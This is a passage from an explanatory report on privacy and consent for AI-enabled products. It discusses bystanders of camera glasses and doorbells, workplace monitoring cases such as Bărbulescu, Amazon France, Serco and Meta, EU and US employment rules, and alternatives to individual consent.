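| Ring of lights around the lens | The bystander has to notice it and object | 3.9 / 5.7 | Tape covers it; sunlight hides it |
| Permission request on the bystander's phone | Wearer and bystander, at every encounter | 5.6 / 5.8 | Unworkable in a crowd |
| Automatic blurring of faces | The manufacturer | 5.6 / 5.4 | Drains the battery; may blur the wrong person |
| Automatic shut-off in sensitive places | The manufacturer and the venue | 6.8 / 6.0 | GPS can't tell one floor from another |

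One of the four trade-offs Wang and colleagues found is that a signal discreet enough not to disrupt the occasion goes unnoticed. In the survey, only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers thought today's indicator lights were adequate. More people wanted a sound, but one wearer in the interviews found the idea of a loud announcement mortifying. Horne reports that hobbyists have physically disabled the recording light on Meta's glasses. Even a perfect light would only inform people, and one wearer asked "What's the point of awareness?" if it doesn't let them stop the recording.

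Refusal signals give bystanders power but make them do the work of refusing. People could signal that they don't want to appear by holding up a palm, wearing a coded tag or having their phones broadcast it. They would have to prepare for cameras they may never encounter, and a manufacturer could ignore the signal. One researcher compared the tags to victim-blaming. None of the wearers chose gestures for public places.

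Automatic protection requires no effort from bystanders but takes control away from the wearer, who may have a good reason to film. Blurring also does little to reassure bystanders, since they can't see that it happened. Participants accepted the loss of control most readily in places like changing rooms, where 60% to 70% chose automatic shut-off.

The last trade-off concerns tracing recordings after they are made, which cannot prevent them and requires people to hand over personal data. A platform could tell people whenever their face appears in an upload, but only if they first gave it an image of their face. Watermarks that identify the device would require wearers to register under their real names.

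Wang and colleagues propose glasses that adapt to the place: they would show bright lights and perhaps blur bystanders on the street, follow agreed preferences in an office, and shut off in a changing room. The glasses haven't been built, and they would collect still more data by constantly detecting where they are. A gym or clinic can get much of the benefit now by barring camera glasses from certain rooms and having staff enforce the rule. Bystanders then don't have to do anything or carry a phone, although staff may not recognise the glasses.

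The most useful change to doorbells would be to have them recognise only people who have enrolled themselves. An owner might invite her sister, for example, who would agree and supply a photo. The system would delete anyone else's face template as soon as it failed to match. It would still measure a courier's face for an instant, which may be unlawful where consent must come first, but it would not keep the measurements. The owner would no longer be able to name a face from last week's video.

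Until manufacturers offer this, owners can leave face recognition off, point the camera at their own doorstep and turn off sound recording. Ring owners can turn on end-to-end encryption, which doesn't work with face recognition. Consumer Reports also advises them to check the sharing settings, because Ring turns some on by default. Hosts with a smart speaker can tell arriving guests about it and mute the microphone if anyone minds.

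## Using AI features on workers who cannot refuse

An employee who dislikes the AI in her company's software has to keep using that software, whereas a guest who dislikes a friend's smart speaker can leave. The manager the employee would complain to may also decide her pay.

### Why an employee's consent rarely counts

Under the GDPR's preamble, consent is not a valid basis for using personal data when there is a clear imbalance of power between a person and the controller. The European Data Protection Board applied this to employment in its 2020 guidelines on consent. Because employees may fear consequences if they refuse, the Board thinks employers should not rely on consent for most of what they do with staff data.

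The guidelines include an example in which employees can give valid consent. A film crew wants to film part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there for their consent. Anyone who prefers to stay off camera gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew leaves, so they can refuse without being disadvantaged. An employee who objects to AI notes in the weekly team meeting has no equivalent meeting to attend instead.

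Employers therefore need a legal basis other than consent, usually the employment contract, a legal obligation or legitimate interests, and all of these require the processing to be necessary. Without such a basis, an employer may be breaking the law even if every employee has signed a consent form. With one, it may lawfully process data without asking for consent, for example by keeping login records to catch intruders.

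Being free to ignore an AI tool may not help much either. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers in healthcare, finance and management who regularly used AI or other automated systems in their jobs. The doctors kept the final decision, but the bankers had to explain loan refusals decided by software, and in management everyone had come to be expected to follow the software's recommendations. A tool that an employer describes as advice can evidently work as an instruction, though 16 interviews are too few to show how common this is.

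### What managers can see

Companies buy AI assistants to save time, but the same software creates records about the people who use it. These examples come from Microsoft's and Slack's documentation and announcements:

| Feature | Intended use | What an employer can learn | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot usage report | Checking whether staff use the licences | When each person last used Copilot in each program | Names stay hidden until an administrator reveals them |
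| Stored Copilot prompts | Legal searches and investigations | What an employee asked, and the answer | Only people with investigation rights can search them |
| Teams transcripts | Notes for people who missed a meeting | Who said what, and when | Sharing settings decide who can open them |
| Teams location from office Wi-Fi | Finding colleagues | Which building someone is in | Off by default, as Microsoft announced it in 2025 |
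| Slack exports | Legal duties and disputes | Private channels and direct messages | Only some plans allow it, and only for workspace owners |

The usage report can expose people who refuse AI. An employee who never opens Copilot appears in it as someone who isn't using a licence the company pays for. If her manager has a target for AI use, her refusal becomes a performance problem.

AI also makes old records much easier to use. Companies could always read their message archives, but someone had to spend days doing it. Within seconds, an assistant can now collect everything a person said about a late project. Microsoft limits Copilot to material the user may already open, so a manager can't use it to search an employee's private mailbox, but she can search a year of transcripts from her own team's meetings.

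### Bărbulescu and the six criteria

The leading European case on monitoring at work concerns Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer who opened a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer clients. The company banned personal use of its equipment, and he had signed the rules. In July 2007 it recorded his messages in real time for about a week. When questioned, he said he had used the account only for work. The company then produced 45 pages of messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate, and dismissed him.

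The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal. In January 2016 the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the 46 states of the Council of Europe, ruled six to one that Romania had not violated the employee's rights. In September 2017 its Grand Chamber reversed that ruling by eleven votes to six, according to the Court's *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017).

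Much depended on what the company had told Bărbulescu. It had sent staff a notice about a colleague it had dismissed for private use of the internet, the telephone and the photocopier. Bărbulescu signed the notice between July 3 and July 13, but the Romanian courts never established whether he did so before the recording started on July 5. The company also does not seem to have told him how far the monitoring went or that it might read his messages. The judges doubted that he could expect much privacy under such strict rules, but held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero" (European Court of Human Rights).

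The judgment sets out six matters that national courts should examine:

1. **Notice.** Did the employer tell staff clearly, and in advance, that it might monitor them and how?
2. **Extent.** Did it record only who wrote to whom and when, or also what they wrote? How much did it cover, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
3. **Reasons.** Did it have a legitimate reason? Reading content needs a weightier one.
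4. **Alternatives.** Could it have achieved its aim without reading everything?
5. **Consequences.** What happened to the employee, and did the employer use the results only for the stated aim?
6. **Safeguards.** In particular, did anything stop the employer from reading messages before it had warned staff that it might?

Employees must also be able to challenge the monitoring in court. The European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) explains that the ruling does not ban monitoring, and Bărbulescu received no compensation for his distress. The ruling binds states, so employees benefit only when their own courts apply it. A company can meet the notice criterion with one clear page in the staff handbook, and employees who need the job will sign it. The questions about the extent of monitoring and the alternatives to it protect employees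 better, because an employer can't satisfy them by getting a signature.

### Amazon's scanners, and what survived the appeal

Workers in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they store, pick or pack. Amazon used the data to calculate 43 quality indicators, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million.

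The CNIL objected to three indicators in particular. The "Stow Machine Gun" flagged an error when someone scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. "Idle time" flagged a scanner inactive for ten minutes or more, and a third indicator flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes. The regulator thought that workers might have to justify every pause, and that the system put them under continuous pressure. According to the CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), Amazon also kept all the data for 31 days, although weekly totals would have been enough for appraisals and training.

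On December 23, 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. It held that the three indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm workers' privacy or their health and safety, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). The court still found it unlawful to keep every indicator for 31 days for several purposes.

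The judges considered each indicator separately. The speed warning applied only to storing items and was meant to catch mistakes, so in their view it didn't make anyone work faster or slower. The idle-time indicator covered only pauses longer than ten minutes. The third indicator operated just before and after scheduled breaks (PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*).

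This approach underrates the combined effect of the warnings, which was the CNIL's main concern. Each warning may be reasonable by itself, but a worker experiences all of them in the same shift. After the fine, Amazon had also offered to raise the idle-time threshold to 30 minutes and switch off the speed warning, as SecurityWeek reported, which suggests it could have run its warehouses with less monitoring. The ruling on storage is easier to apply to AI features. A company may have a good reason to produce a meeting transcript or a usage figure but no reason to keep it for a month.

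Employee monitoring was still among the CNIL's main subjects for sanctions in 2025, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026). In December 2024, the CNIL fined a property company €40,000, partly for software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers and counted time without keyboard or mouse activity as inactivity. An employee on the phone or in a meeting could have looked idle.

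### Serco's face scanners

Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in Britain, had staff clock in by face at 38 centres, and also by fingerprint at two of them. The scanner took three photographs of each employee, converted them into a biometric map and stored it. At each shift it compared a new image with the stored maps and passed on the employee's number and the time. Serco told the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that people had shared their cards or falsified sign-in sheets, and that only biometrics could prevent this.

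The ICO rejected Serco's reasons in February 2024. Serco needed to record working hours to pay people, but did not need to scan their faces to do so. It had no figures on how many employees cheated and did not explain why it couldn't discipline those who did. Neither the employment contract nor legitimate interests could therefore justify the scans. The ICO's *Enforcement Notice* (2024) also records that Serco wrote its assessment of legitimate interests only after introducing the scanners and hearing from the regulator.

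Serco's first assessment described an opt-out as "unsuitable". From April 2021 the company promised to consider another method if someone raised concerns, but its procedures gave staff little indication of this, and refusing to enrol could lead to disciplinary action. When one employee complained, Serco offered a meeting with the scanner's supplier and told the employee to use the system on returning to work.

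The scanners covered 2,283 people. Serco reported one complaint and the ICO received one, and the investigation began only because an ICO employee happened to see a scanner in use. Serco said the technology had been "well-received" and its lawyers had approved it, according to National Technology News' *ICO orders leisure firm to stop using facial recognition to monitor staff*. The small number of complaints is poor evidence that staff welcomed the scanners, since they believed they had to use them to be paid. The ICO ordered Serco and its partner trusts to stop within three months and delete the biometric data they had no legal duty to keep (ICO, 2024).

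### Meta records its staff to train AI

Bărbulescu's employer, Amazon and Serco were all checking on their workers. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would use its workers as a source of training data. Its Model Capability Initiative would log their keystrokes and mouse clicks, because AI agents that operate computers need examples of how people use computers. Meta promised not to use the data for anything else.

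More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the programme. At the start of June, Meta told staff they could pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request for a permanent exemption.

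To avoid the logging for an eight-hour day, a worker would have needed sixteen half-hour pauses, if Meta allowed them back to back. Asking for an exemption meant telling the employer about the objection. Neither option would make consent freely given under European law.

Meta paused the programme on June 22 after the system let the whole company see sensitive data (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described it as suspended after the protests and the leak. Meta's promise about what the data would be used for had not covered the risk that colleagues might read it.

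A European employer that copied the programme would have trouble showing that it had no alternative. It could pay volunteers to perform sample tasks on a separate computer, which would probably produce less natural data but would keep other people's messages out of the log. An employer's interest in checking that people do their jobs also doesn't extend to recording them to build a product.

### What employees can decide together

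Individual employees can rarely refuse, but in some countries their elected representatives can. German employees may elect a works council, and under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that monitors behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess AI can call in an expert at the employer's expense without proving that it needs one.

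In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court found a limit to works councils' right of co-determination (case 24 BVGa 1/24). A manufacturer had allowed staff to use ChatGPT through a browser with private accounts, and had published guidelines for its use. The group works council asked for an emergency order to block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines. The court refused. It reasoned that OpenAI might collect data about how employees used ChatGPT, but the employer couldn't see that data and so wasn't monitoring anyone. It also found that rules on which tools employees may use for their work fall outside co-determination.

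The outcome of the case depended on employees using private accounts. A company that buys Copilot or a business version of ChatGPT usually gets usage reports and searchable records, so it will probably need the works council's agreement. An employer could avoid this by leaving staff to use their own accounts, but it would have less control over where its confidential documents go.

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult an elected committee, the CSE, before introducing new technology. The committee can't veto the plan, but the employer has to wait for its opinion. In February 2025 the court in Nanterre suspended a company's new AI tools because it had put them into use before the consultation ended. The company called this a pilot, but the judge considered it a first stage of deployment because staff were already working with the tools.

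The Nanterre ruling matters for default-on features because a supplier may switch one on before the employer has planned anything. An administrator who leaves a new feature running "to see how it goes" may already have started a rollout that the committee was entitled to comment on. Where staff have no works council or committee, as in most small firms, the employer does not have to consult anyone.

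### The AI Act's rules for workplaces

Since February 2, 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not use software to check whether its agents sound cheerful. Fatigue counts as a physical state rather than an emotion, so the ban does not cover systems that warn tired drivers. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

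Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban also doesn't cover software that guesses mood from written text, because text is not biometric data. A meeting assistant that rates an employee's enthusiasm from a transcript may therefore be legal, while one that uses her tone of voice is not, though she would hardly notice the difference. The GDPR still applies to ratings based on transcripts, and an employer would struggle to show why it needed them.

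The Act will also require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system. These include systems meant to monitor and evaluate people's performance, allocate tasks according to their behaviour, or decide on promotion and dismissal. This requirement was due to start on August 2, 2026, but this year's amendments moved it to December 2, 2027. The GDPR already requires employers to tell people how their data is used.

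An ordinary meeting summary is not high-risk. An employer that starts using the summaries to score its staff changes the system's purpose, and may take on the much heavier duties that the Act places on providers.

### The United States

American employers are fairly free to monitor their own computers. Federal wiretap law has exceptions for business use and for consent, and an employee who signs the handbook has usually given that consent. New York requires private employers to tell new staff in writing about electronic monitoring and get them to acknowledge it. Connecticut and Delaware have similar rules, but none of the three states' rules gives workers a right to refuse.

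California has gone further than most states. Its privacy act has fully covered employees of larger businesses since 2023, so they can ask what information their employer holds about them. Under regulations that took effect in January 2026, a business must assess the risks before it uses automated systems to infer workers' performance, reliability or similar traits from systematic observation. If the observation began before the regulations took effect, the business has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment.

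From January 1, 2027, California employers that let technology replace or largely replace human judgment on hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal must tell people beforehand. Employers must also explain the decision on request and usually offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. These duties don't apply if a manager who understands the output actually makes the decision. They also don't cover a summary that nobody uses for such a decision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill on automated discipline and dismissal in October 2025.

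Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. Unions can sometimes get more than notice. The National Labor Relations Board held in 1997 that an employer had to bargain over hidden cameras, and a union could argue that the same duty applies to software that records what its members type.

### Whether monitoring works

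In 2022, Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar pooled 70 samples from earlier research on electronic monitoring at work. On average, monitoring had no relation to performance (a correlation of −0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), though employers often assume it helps. Monitoring was linked to slightly more stress (0.11), slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more misconduct, such as wasting time or breaking rules (0.09).

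Daniel Ravid and colleagues reached much the same result a year later with 94 samples totalling 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and monitored workers were more stressed whatever form the monitoring took. Workers viewed monitoring more favourably when it was open and less invasive.

These effects are small. A correlation of 0.11 means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. Some of the studies are surveys, so the stress may have come before the monitoring, and most are older than today's AI assistants. An average near zero can also combine monitoring that helps, such as quick feedback on a simple task, with monitoring that makes people worse at a difficult one. But an employer that monitors staff to raise productivity has to show a benefit, and there is almost no evidence of one in this research.

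Employers have better reasons than productivity to monitor workers, and this research doesn't address them. A company needs login records to notice that someone has stolen a password. EU law requires investment firms to record calls about client orders and normally keep the recordings for five years. A camera that detects a driver falling asleep may save lives. It would be unreasonable to let employees opt out of all of these.

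Each of these reasons justifies a particular record and little else. The duty to record client orders doesn't cover the traders' weekly team meeting, and a security log doesn't have to include the text of messages unless something has gone wrong. Serco had a real problem with time sheets, but its remedy was far out of proportion to the problem it could prove. An employer that cites security should be willing to bar line managers from the data, since managers don't need it to catch intruders.

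### Transcribing every team meeting

Suppose a company in Lyon sets its video software to transcribe all team meetings. The transcripts name each speaker and stay on the server for a year, and the team's manager can read them and search them with an AI assistant. The company wants the transcripts to help absent colleagues catch up and everyone remember what they agreed.

A company can give proper notice of meeting transcription by writing to staff beforehand to explain who can read the transcripts and for how long. A banner at the start of the meeting comes too late, because people have already joined. The company also has to finish consulting its CSE (works council) before it tries the feature on even one team.

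The extent of the monitoring is a serious problem. The software records the content of every meeting, including the first few minutes, when someone may mention a sick child or a pregnancy. The recording has no end date.

There are good reasons to use AI features at work. For *AutoMeet*, Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025) built a prototype that turns recordings into searchable minutes, showed it to developers in the car industry and received 42 replies to a survey. The developers spent about half their working time in meetings, and only 38.5% of those meetings produced minutes. They guessed that full use of such a system could make a fifth of the meetings unnecessary, saving about 10.5% of working time. Even if that estimate is optimistic, the benefit would be large.

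Transcribing meetings is useful because it produces minutes, but the company doesn't need a year of verbatim transcripts to get them. Organisers could start the transcription only when a meeting needs it, have someone correct a short summary, and then delete the recording and the transcript. Absent colleagues would still learn what the team decided, so the default fails the test of whether a less intrusive alternative would work.

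The consequences depend on what the manager does with the transcripts. If she quotes a remark from March in an appraisal in December, the company is no longer using the transcripts for its stated aim. The remark may also have been transcribed wrongly. The prototype made about one error for every four words when a single person gave a clear presentation, and about two for every three words in its worst case, which included a group discussion. For example, it transcribed "sintering" as "centering". Better software makes fewer mistakes.

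Most of the developers were willing to let the company record their meetings, with an average answer of 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). However, they were asked about recordings that would be deleted after processing and never used for anything else, so their answers don't support a searchable archive. Of four privacy features, they cared most about being able to start and stop the recording easily. Some worried that recording would inhibit open discussion or preserve statements that nobody had meant to be permanent.

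On these criteria, the company should leave transcription off by default. It could defend a version in which the organiser starts the notes for a stated reason, anyone present can pause them, the transcript is deleted after a few days, and managers may not use it in appraisals. The company has to build the ban on appraisal use into the software's permissions as well as the handbook, because the manager could otherwise still ask the assistant who has been holding up the project.

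## Deciding what to do where individual consent cannot work

A manager who wants to transcribe a meeting can ask the colleagues attending for consent, but not everyone they will mention. Solove (2024) argues in *Murky Consent* that the problem is far wider and that express consent "cannot scale", even for people who have an account and see the request.

His claim combines several problems that need different remedies:

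- Companies would have to send people more requests than anyone can answer.
- People can't know what a company will later do with their data.
- One person's consent can expose others.
- Sometimes nobody is available to ask.

### More requests than anyone can answer

US privacy law relies heavily on giving people rights over their data and leaving them to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each use. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) calls this approach *privacy self-management*.

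In 2008, McDonald and Cranor estimated in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* how long people would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visit. The typical policy on 75 popular websites had 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read. From audience figures, they estimated that an American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's conclusion says 201 hours, but its table gives 244.) Skimming each policy for one answer would still take 154 hours a year. Cranor later said that even she, who studies these policies, doesn't spend that long reading them (Tkacik 2017, *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*).

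The number of sites is a rough projection from monthly and weekly data, and few people need to check every site they visit. But policies have grown longer. Solove cites an average of 3,964 words for the twenty most-used apps in 2018, and reading 1,462 policies of that length would take about 386 hours. A chatbot can now read a policy in seconds, which spares people who use one much of this reading.

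A company can still ask about one feature, and the email provider in Lyon needs only one answer from the sister. But if every company asked about everything, a household with 15 products, each with four AI functions and separate questions about run-time use and training, would face 120 questions before the first update. People faced with that many questions click whatever makes them go away, as they do with cookie banners. Solove thinks the result can be worse than not asking, because the company now has a recorded "yes" and may feel entitled to do more with the data.

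He would therefore ask people explicitly only about riskier uses, and rely on a notice and an opt-out for low-risk ones. Under this approach, a company could switch on harmless features by default but would ask before its software read private mail.

### Uses that nobody can foresee

Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he doesn't know enough to decide whether to use a smart doorbell. He would have to question the engineers, read the contracts with suppliers and find out what other data the company combines with the recordings. A short notice leaves out these details, and few people would understand one that included them.

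Training a model on people's data also allows uses that even the company can't predict. Pistilli and Trevelin imagine a voice actor who provides recordings for audiobooks. A model trained on those recordings could also make the actor's voice give financial advice, endorse a politician or deliver hate speech. They call this the *scope problem*.

Pistilli and Trevelin's *temporality problem* is that an actor whose recordings trained a model can't take them back out. Developers can make removal easier by dividing the training data into portions, so that they need to retrain only part of the system, but this is hard at scale. Retraining also can't recall speech that people have already generated and shared. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe an *autonomy trap*, in which someone who shares their financial history today may help to build the system that later refuses them a loan.

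These arguments are much stronger against training than against use at run time. If only the sister sees a summary, and the provider deletes it when she closes the thread, there are no later uses to foresee. A company can make consent more meaningful by narrowing what it asks people to agree to. Pistilli and Trevelin's own example of consent done well is Apple's health software, which lets users control what data they share, with whom and for what purpose.

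### When one person's agreement exposes others

The brother wrote the emails that his sister's AI reads, but a company can also learn about people from data they never supplied. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) gives the example of Target, a US retailer that wanted to know which customers were pregnant. Target's analysts looked for distinctive patterns in the purchases of the few who had signed up for its baby shower registry, then searched for the same patterns in other customers' records.

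Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for cases where a few people's disclosures expose everyone who resembles them. As the people who agree become more representative of the whole population, everyone else gains less by refusing.

Suppose that 5% of an email provider's customers let it use their emails to train a model that detects signs of depression. The provider could then run the model on every customer's emails, including those of the 95% who kept theirs out of the training. A rule against inferring depression from customers' emails would protect that 95% far better than another training opt-out.

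*A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) builds a legal theory around the fact that data about one person can be used against another. In its hypothetical example, Adam and Ben have the same tattoo. Adam, a former gang member, posts a picture of his tattoo on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. A company uses the site's pictures to build a recognition tool for the police, who detain Ben because of his tattoo. Giving Adam stronger rights would not help Ben, because Adam agreed to the collection and approves of the use.

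Viljoen calls the relationship between Adam and the company *vertical* and the relationship between Adam and Ben *horizontal*. Privacy law mostly regulates vertical relationships, but she thinks much of the value and harm of data comes from horizontal ones, because companies use data about some people to predict or influence others like them. She concludes that decisions about such data should be collective and democratic. Ben would then have a say, but he could still be outvoted.

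### Asking everyone

If one person can't consent on behalf of others, everyone in a meeting has to agree to AI notes, and a single refusal rules them out. Suppose 12 people attend and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that everyone agrees is 0.95^12, or about 54%, so nearly half of such meetings would have no AI notes even though each person is 95% likely to accept them.

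| People who must all agree | If each refuses with probability 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 90% | 64% |
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 12 | 89% | 54% | 7% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.6% | Almost never |

Real refusals are correlated. The same colleagues may all agree when planning a party and all object when discussing a dismissal. If everyone always made the same choice, all 12 would agree 95% of the time. Pressure to conform also raises the number of agreements, but without making anyone more willing.

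When one person in a meeting of twelve objects to AI notes and the organiser turns them off, consent has worked. But the other eleven lose the notes and may resent whoever objected. In a lecture with 100 people, requiring everyone to agree is almost the same as banning AI notes.

The rule also requires knowing whom to ask. The mother whose illness the siblings discuss isn't on their email thread, and a courier reaches the doorbell before its owner knows who is coming. To ask every stranger in a video for permission, a company would have to identify and contact them, which would usually require more personal data than the feature itself uses. Rewording the consent request or enlarging its button would not solve this problem.

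### Judging the use as well as the agreement

Barocas and Nissenbaum recommend learning from medicine, where consent isn't the patient's only protection. Before patients see a consent form for an experimental treatment, experts and an ethics board have already decided that the treatment's likely value justifies the risk. In data protection, Barocas and Nissenbaum complain, a signature or a failure to opt out has often been enough to make almost any practice acceptable.

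An ethics board for AI features would need a standard, and *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposes one that ties privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information. These norms cover what information is appropriate there and whom it may reach. A patient tells her doctor things she would not tell her employer, and the doctor may pass them to a specialist but not to the employer. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) adds that clearer notices can't replace such norms, because people can't understand all the relevant facts when they agree.

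This standard does not require individual consent, so it can cover the brother, who told his sister about their mother's illness in confidence. A summary that only she sees gives the same information to the same reader, while training a model on his message takes the information outside that exchange. Under the same standard, a neighbour happening to see someone come home is different from a doorbell keeping a searchable list of her arrivals.

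*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes contextual integrity as possibly the dominant theory among policy-oriented privacy scholars in law and computer science. The theory's obvious weakness is that companies can change norms by changing defaults. If every inbox summarises mail for five years, people will come to expect it whether or not they wanted it. A reviewer should therefore start from what people expected before the feature arrived, and ask whether the change serves the setting's purpose, such as letting relatives talk frankly.

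Solove would keep consent but make it much weaker. He calls most agreement to data use *murky consent*, somewhere between a real yes and no consent at all, and thinks it should give companies only a limited licence. They would have four duties:

- to ask in a way that suits the risk, without manipulation
- to respect people's reasonable expectations
- to put people's interests ahead of their own
- to avoid unreasonable risks to individuals or society

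If customers would not reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, adding a sentence to its privacy notice would not make the training acceptable.

Solove wants companies to feel unsure of their legal position so that they handle data cautiously. That could work with a vigorous regulator, but with a weak one, a cautious company would hold back while a reckless competitor went ahead. His approach also assumes a person who has at least clicked something or failed to opt out. The brother has done neither, so only the duty to avoid risks to society clearly protects him.

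### The case for keeping consent

People want different things, and consent is the simplest way to respect that. Solove accepts that some people gladly trade personal data for a discount or let a company track their location because they find it useful. A ban on email summaries would protect the brother's messages but take a useful tool from a sister with dyslexia. If the law overrode every consent given in a hurry or without full information, people would rarely decide anything for themselves.

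Giving up on consent also means someone else decides. Regulators are slow and can't know what each person values. Companies know their products well but profit from using the data. A majority may not care about something that matters a great deal to a few people. Critics of consent have shown that individual choice works badly, but they still need to show that these alternatives would work better.

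Software could also answer some of the requests. Solove doubts this because weighing risks against benefits is harder to automate than a blanket refusal. Earlier attempts, such as Do Not Track, had little effect. But an AI assistant can now follow fairly detailed instructions, such as "allow captions, refuse anything that stores my voice, and ask me about health data". Hutiri and colleagues would use similar software agents to check each use of an artist's work. Such agents could greatly reduce the number of questions people have to answer, but they would not reveal unforeseen uses or protect anyone who hasn't given instructions.

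Consent therefore works reasonably well when a company can reach the person, the use is narrow, the person loses little by refusing, and the data are mostly their own. All of these conditions hold when an email provider asks customers whether it may finish their sentences, but none hold for couriers whom a doorbell recognises.

### Six substitutes for consent

Where these conditions fail, a company or lawmaker can combine several substitutes. None solves all four problems in every case:

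| Substitute | Too many requests | Unknown later uses | One person exposing others | Nobody to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Solves | Only uses the ban covers | Solves for those uses | Solves for those uses |
| Duty of loyalty | Mostly solves | Helps | Only if the company owes it to non-customers | Only if the company owes it to non-customers |
| Limits on retention and reuse | Helps | Mostly solves | Helps | Limits the harm |
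| Collective bargaining | Solves for members | Helps if members can renegotiate | Only among members | Only for members |
| Machine-readable signals | Mostly solves | Does not solve | Does not solve | Only if the other device can read the signal |
| Guaranteed route without AI | Does not solve | Solves for those who take it | Helps a little | Does not solve |

A ban doesn't depend on anyone's consent, so it protects a courier as well as a customer. The EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions from their faces or voices works this way. Solove points to the regulation of medicines and cars as a model. US regulators keep drugs off the market when the benefits don't outweigh the known risks, and set minimum safety standards for vehicles, but people can still choose among the products that pass.

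Bans miss uses their drafters didn't think of, and they stop some good ones, such as glasses that tell a blind wearer which friend has walked in. Narrow exceptions can allow some of these good uses.

A *duty of loyalty* requires a company to put people's interests before its own. It can cover uses that no lawmaker foresaw, and customers don't have to read anything to benefit. But a company can't put both siblings first if the sister wants summaries and the brother objects. If it owes loyalty only to its customers, the duty could make him worse off, since serving her well might mean extracting everything useful from his messages. The duty should therefore include people whose data the company receives through its customers, at least by forbidding the company to use their data against them. Customers might still have to pay more if companies earned less from data.

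Limits on retention and reuse deal most directly with unknown later uses, because a company can't find a new purpose for a recording it has deleted. They also reduce the harm to people nobody could ask, although they don't prevent the first use. But these limits can hurt some people. An employee may need a deleted transcript to prove what her manager said, and speakers with uncommon accents may wait longer for accurate captions if developers can't reuse recordings. A company could let people save a record they need for a dispute, and developers could pay volunteers for recordings to improve captions.

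Collective bargaining suits people who share an employer or a profession. Works councils do this in Germany, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA has made agreements with two AI voice companies that let performers opt in or out. Pistilli and Trevelin think it remains unclear how much those agreements protect performers. A union can afford lawyers and need not accept the first offer, but a collective agreement may harm members who wanted something else, as well as outsiders. A works council might accept call recording in return for a promise about appraisals, without asking the customers who would be recorded. Viljoen finds that private *data trusts*, which pool people's rights over their data, also leave outsiders unrepresented. They usually represent the people who supply the data, but not those on whom companies will use the results.

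A machine-readable signal lets people state a preference once, as Global Privacy Control does for the sale of data. Websites have used a file called robots.txt since the 1990s to tell crawlers which pages to avoid, and newer proposals add separate choices about AI training and AI outputs. Obeying these files is largely voluntary, and Hutiri and colleagues cite research finding that crawlers comply less as the instructions become stricter. In the physical world, a camera might have to identify a person before it could look up their refusal. People without the right device would be worse off if companies took the absence of a signal as agreement. Signals work best where the law requires companies to obey them and to treat a missing signal as a refusal.

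A guaranteed alternative without AI helps people who would otherwise lose too much by refusing. A patient could see the same doctor with notes typed by hand, or a school could have a search engine without AI answers. People would still be asked just as many questions, and the alternative can't help a courier who never learns there was a choice. Staff have to maintain two systems, and everyone may share the cost. The alternative can also become slower and worse until hardly anyone uses it, and the organisation can then cite low demand as the reason to close it. An organisation that offers an alternative should compare waiting times and prices for both options.

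Given these limits, a provider of automatic email summaries could ask the account holder once, delete its working copies, and never train on messages from other people. A law could require doorbell manufacturers to restrict recognition to people who have enrolled.

### What bystanders are owed that users are not

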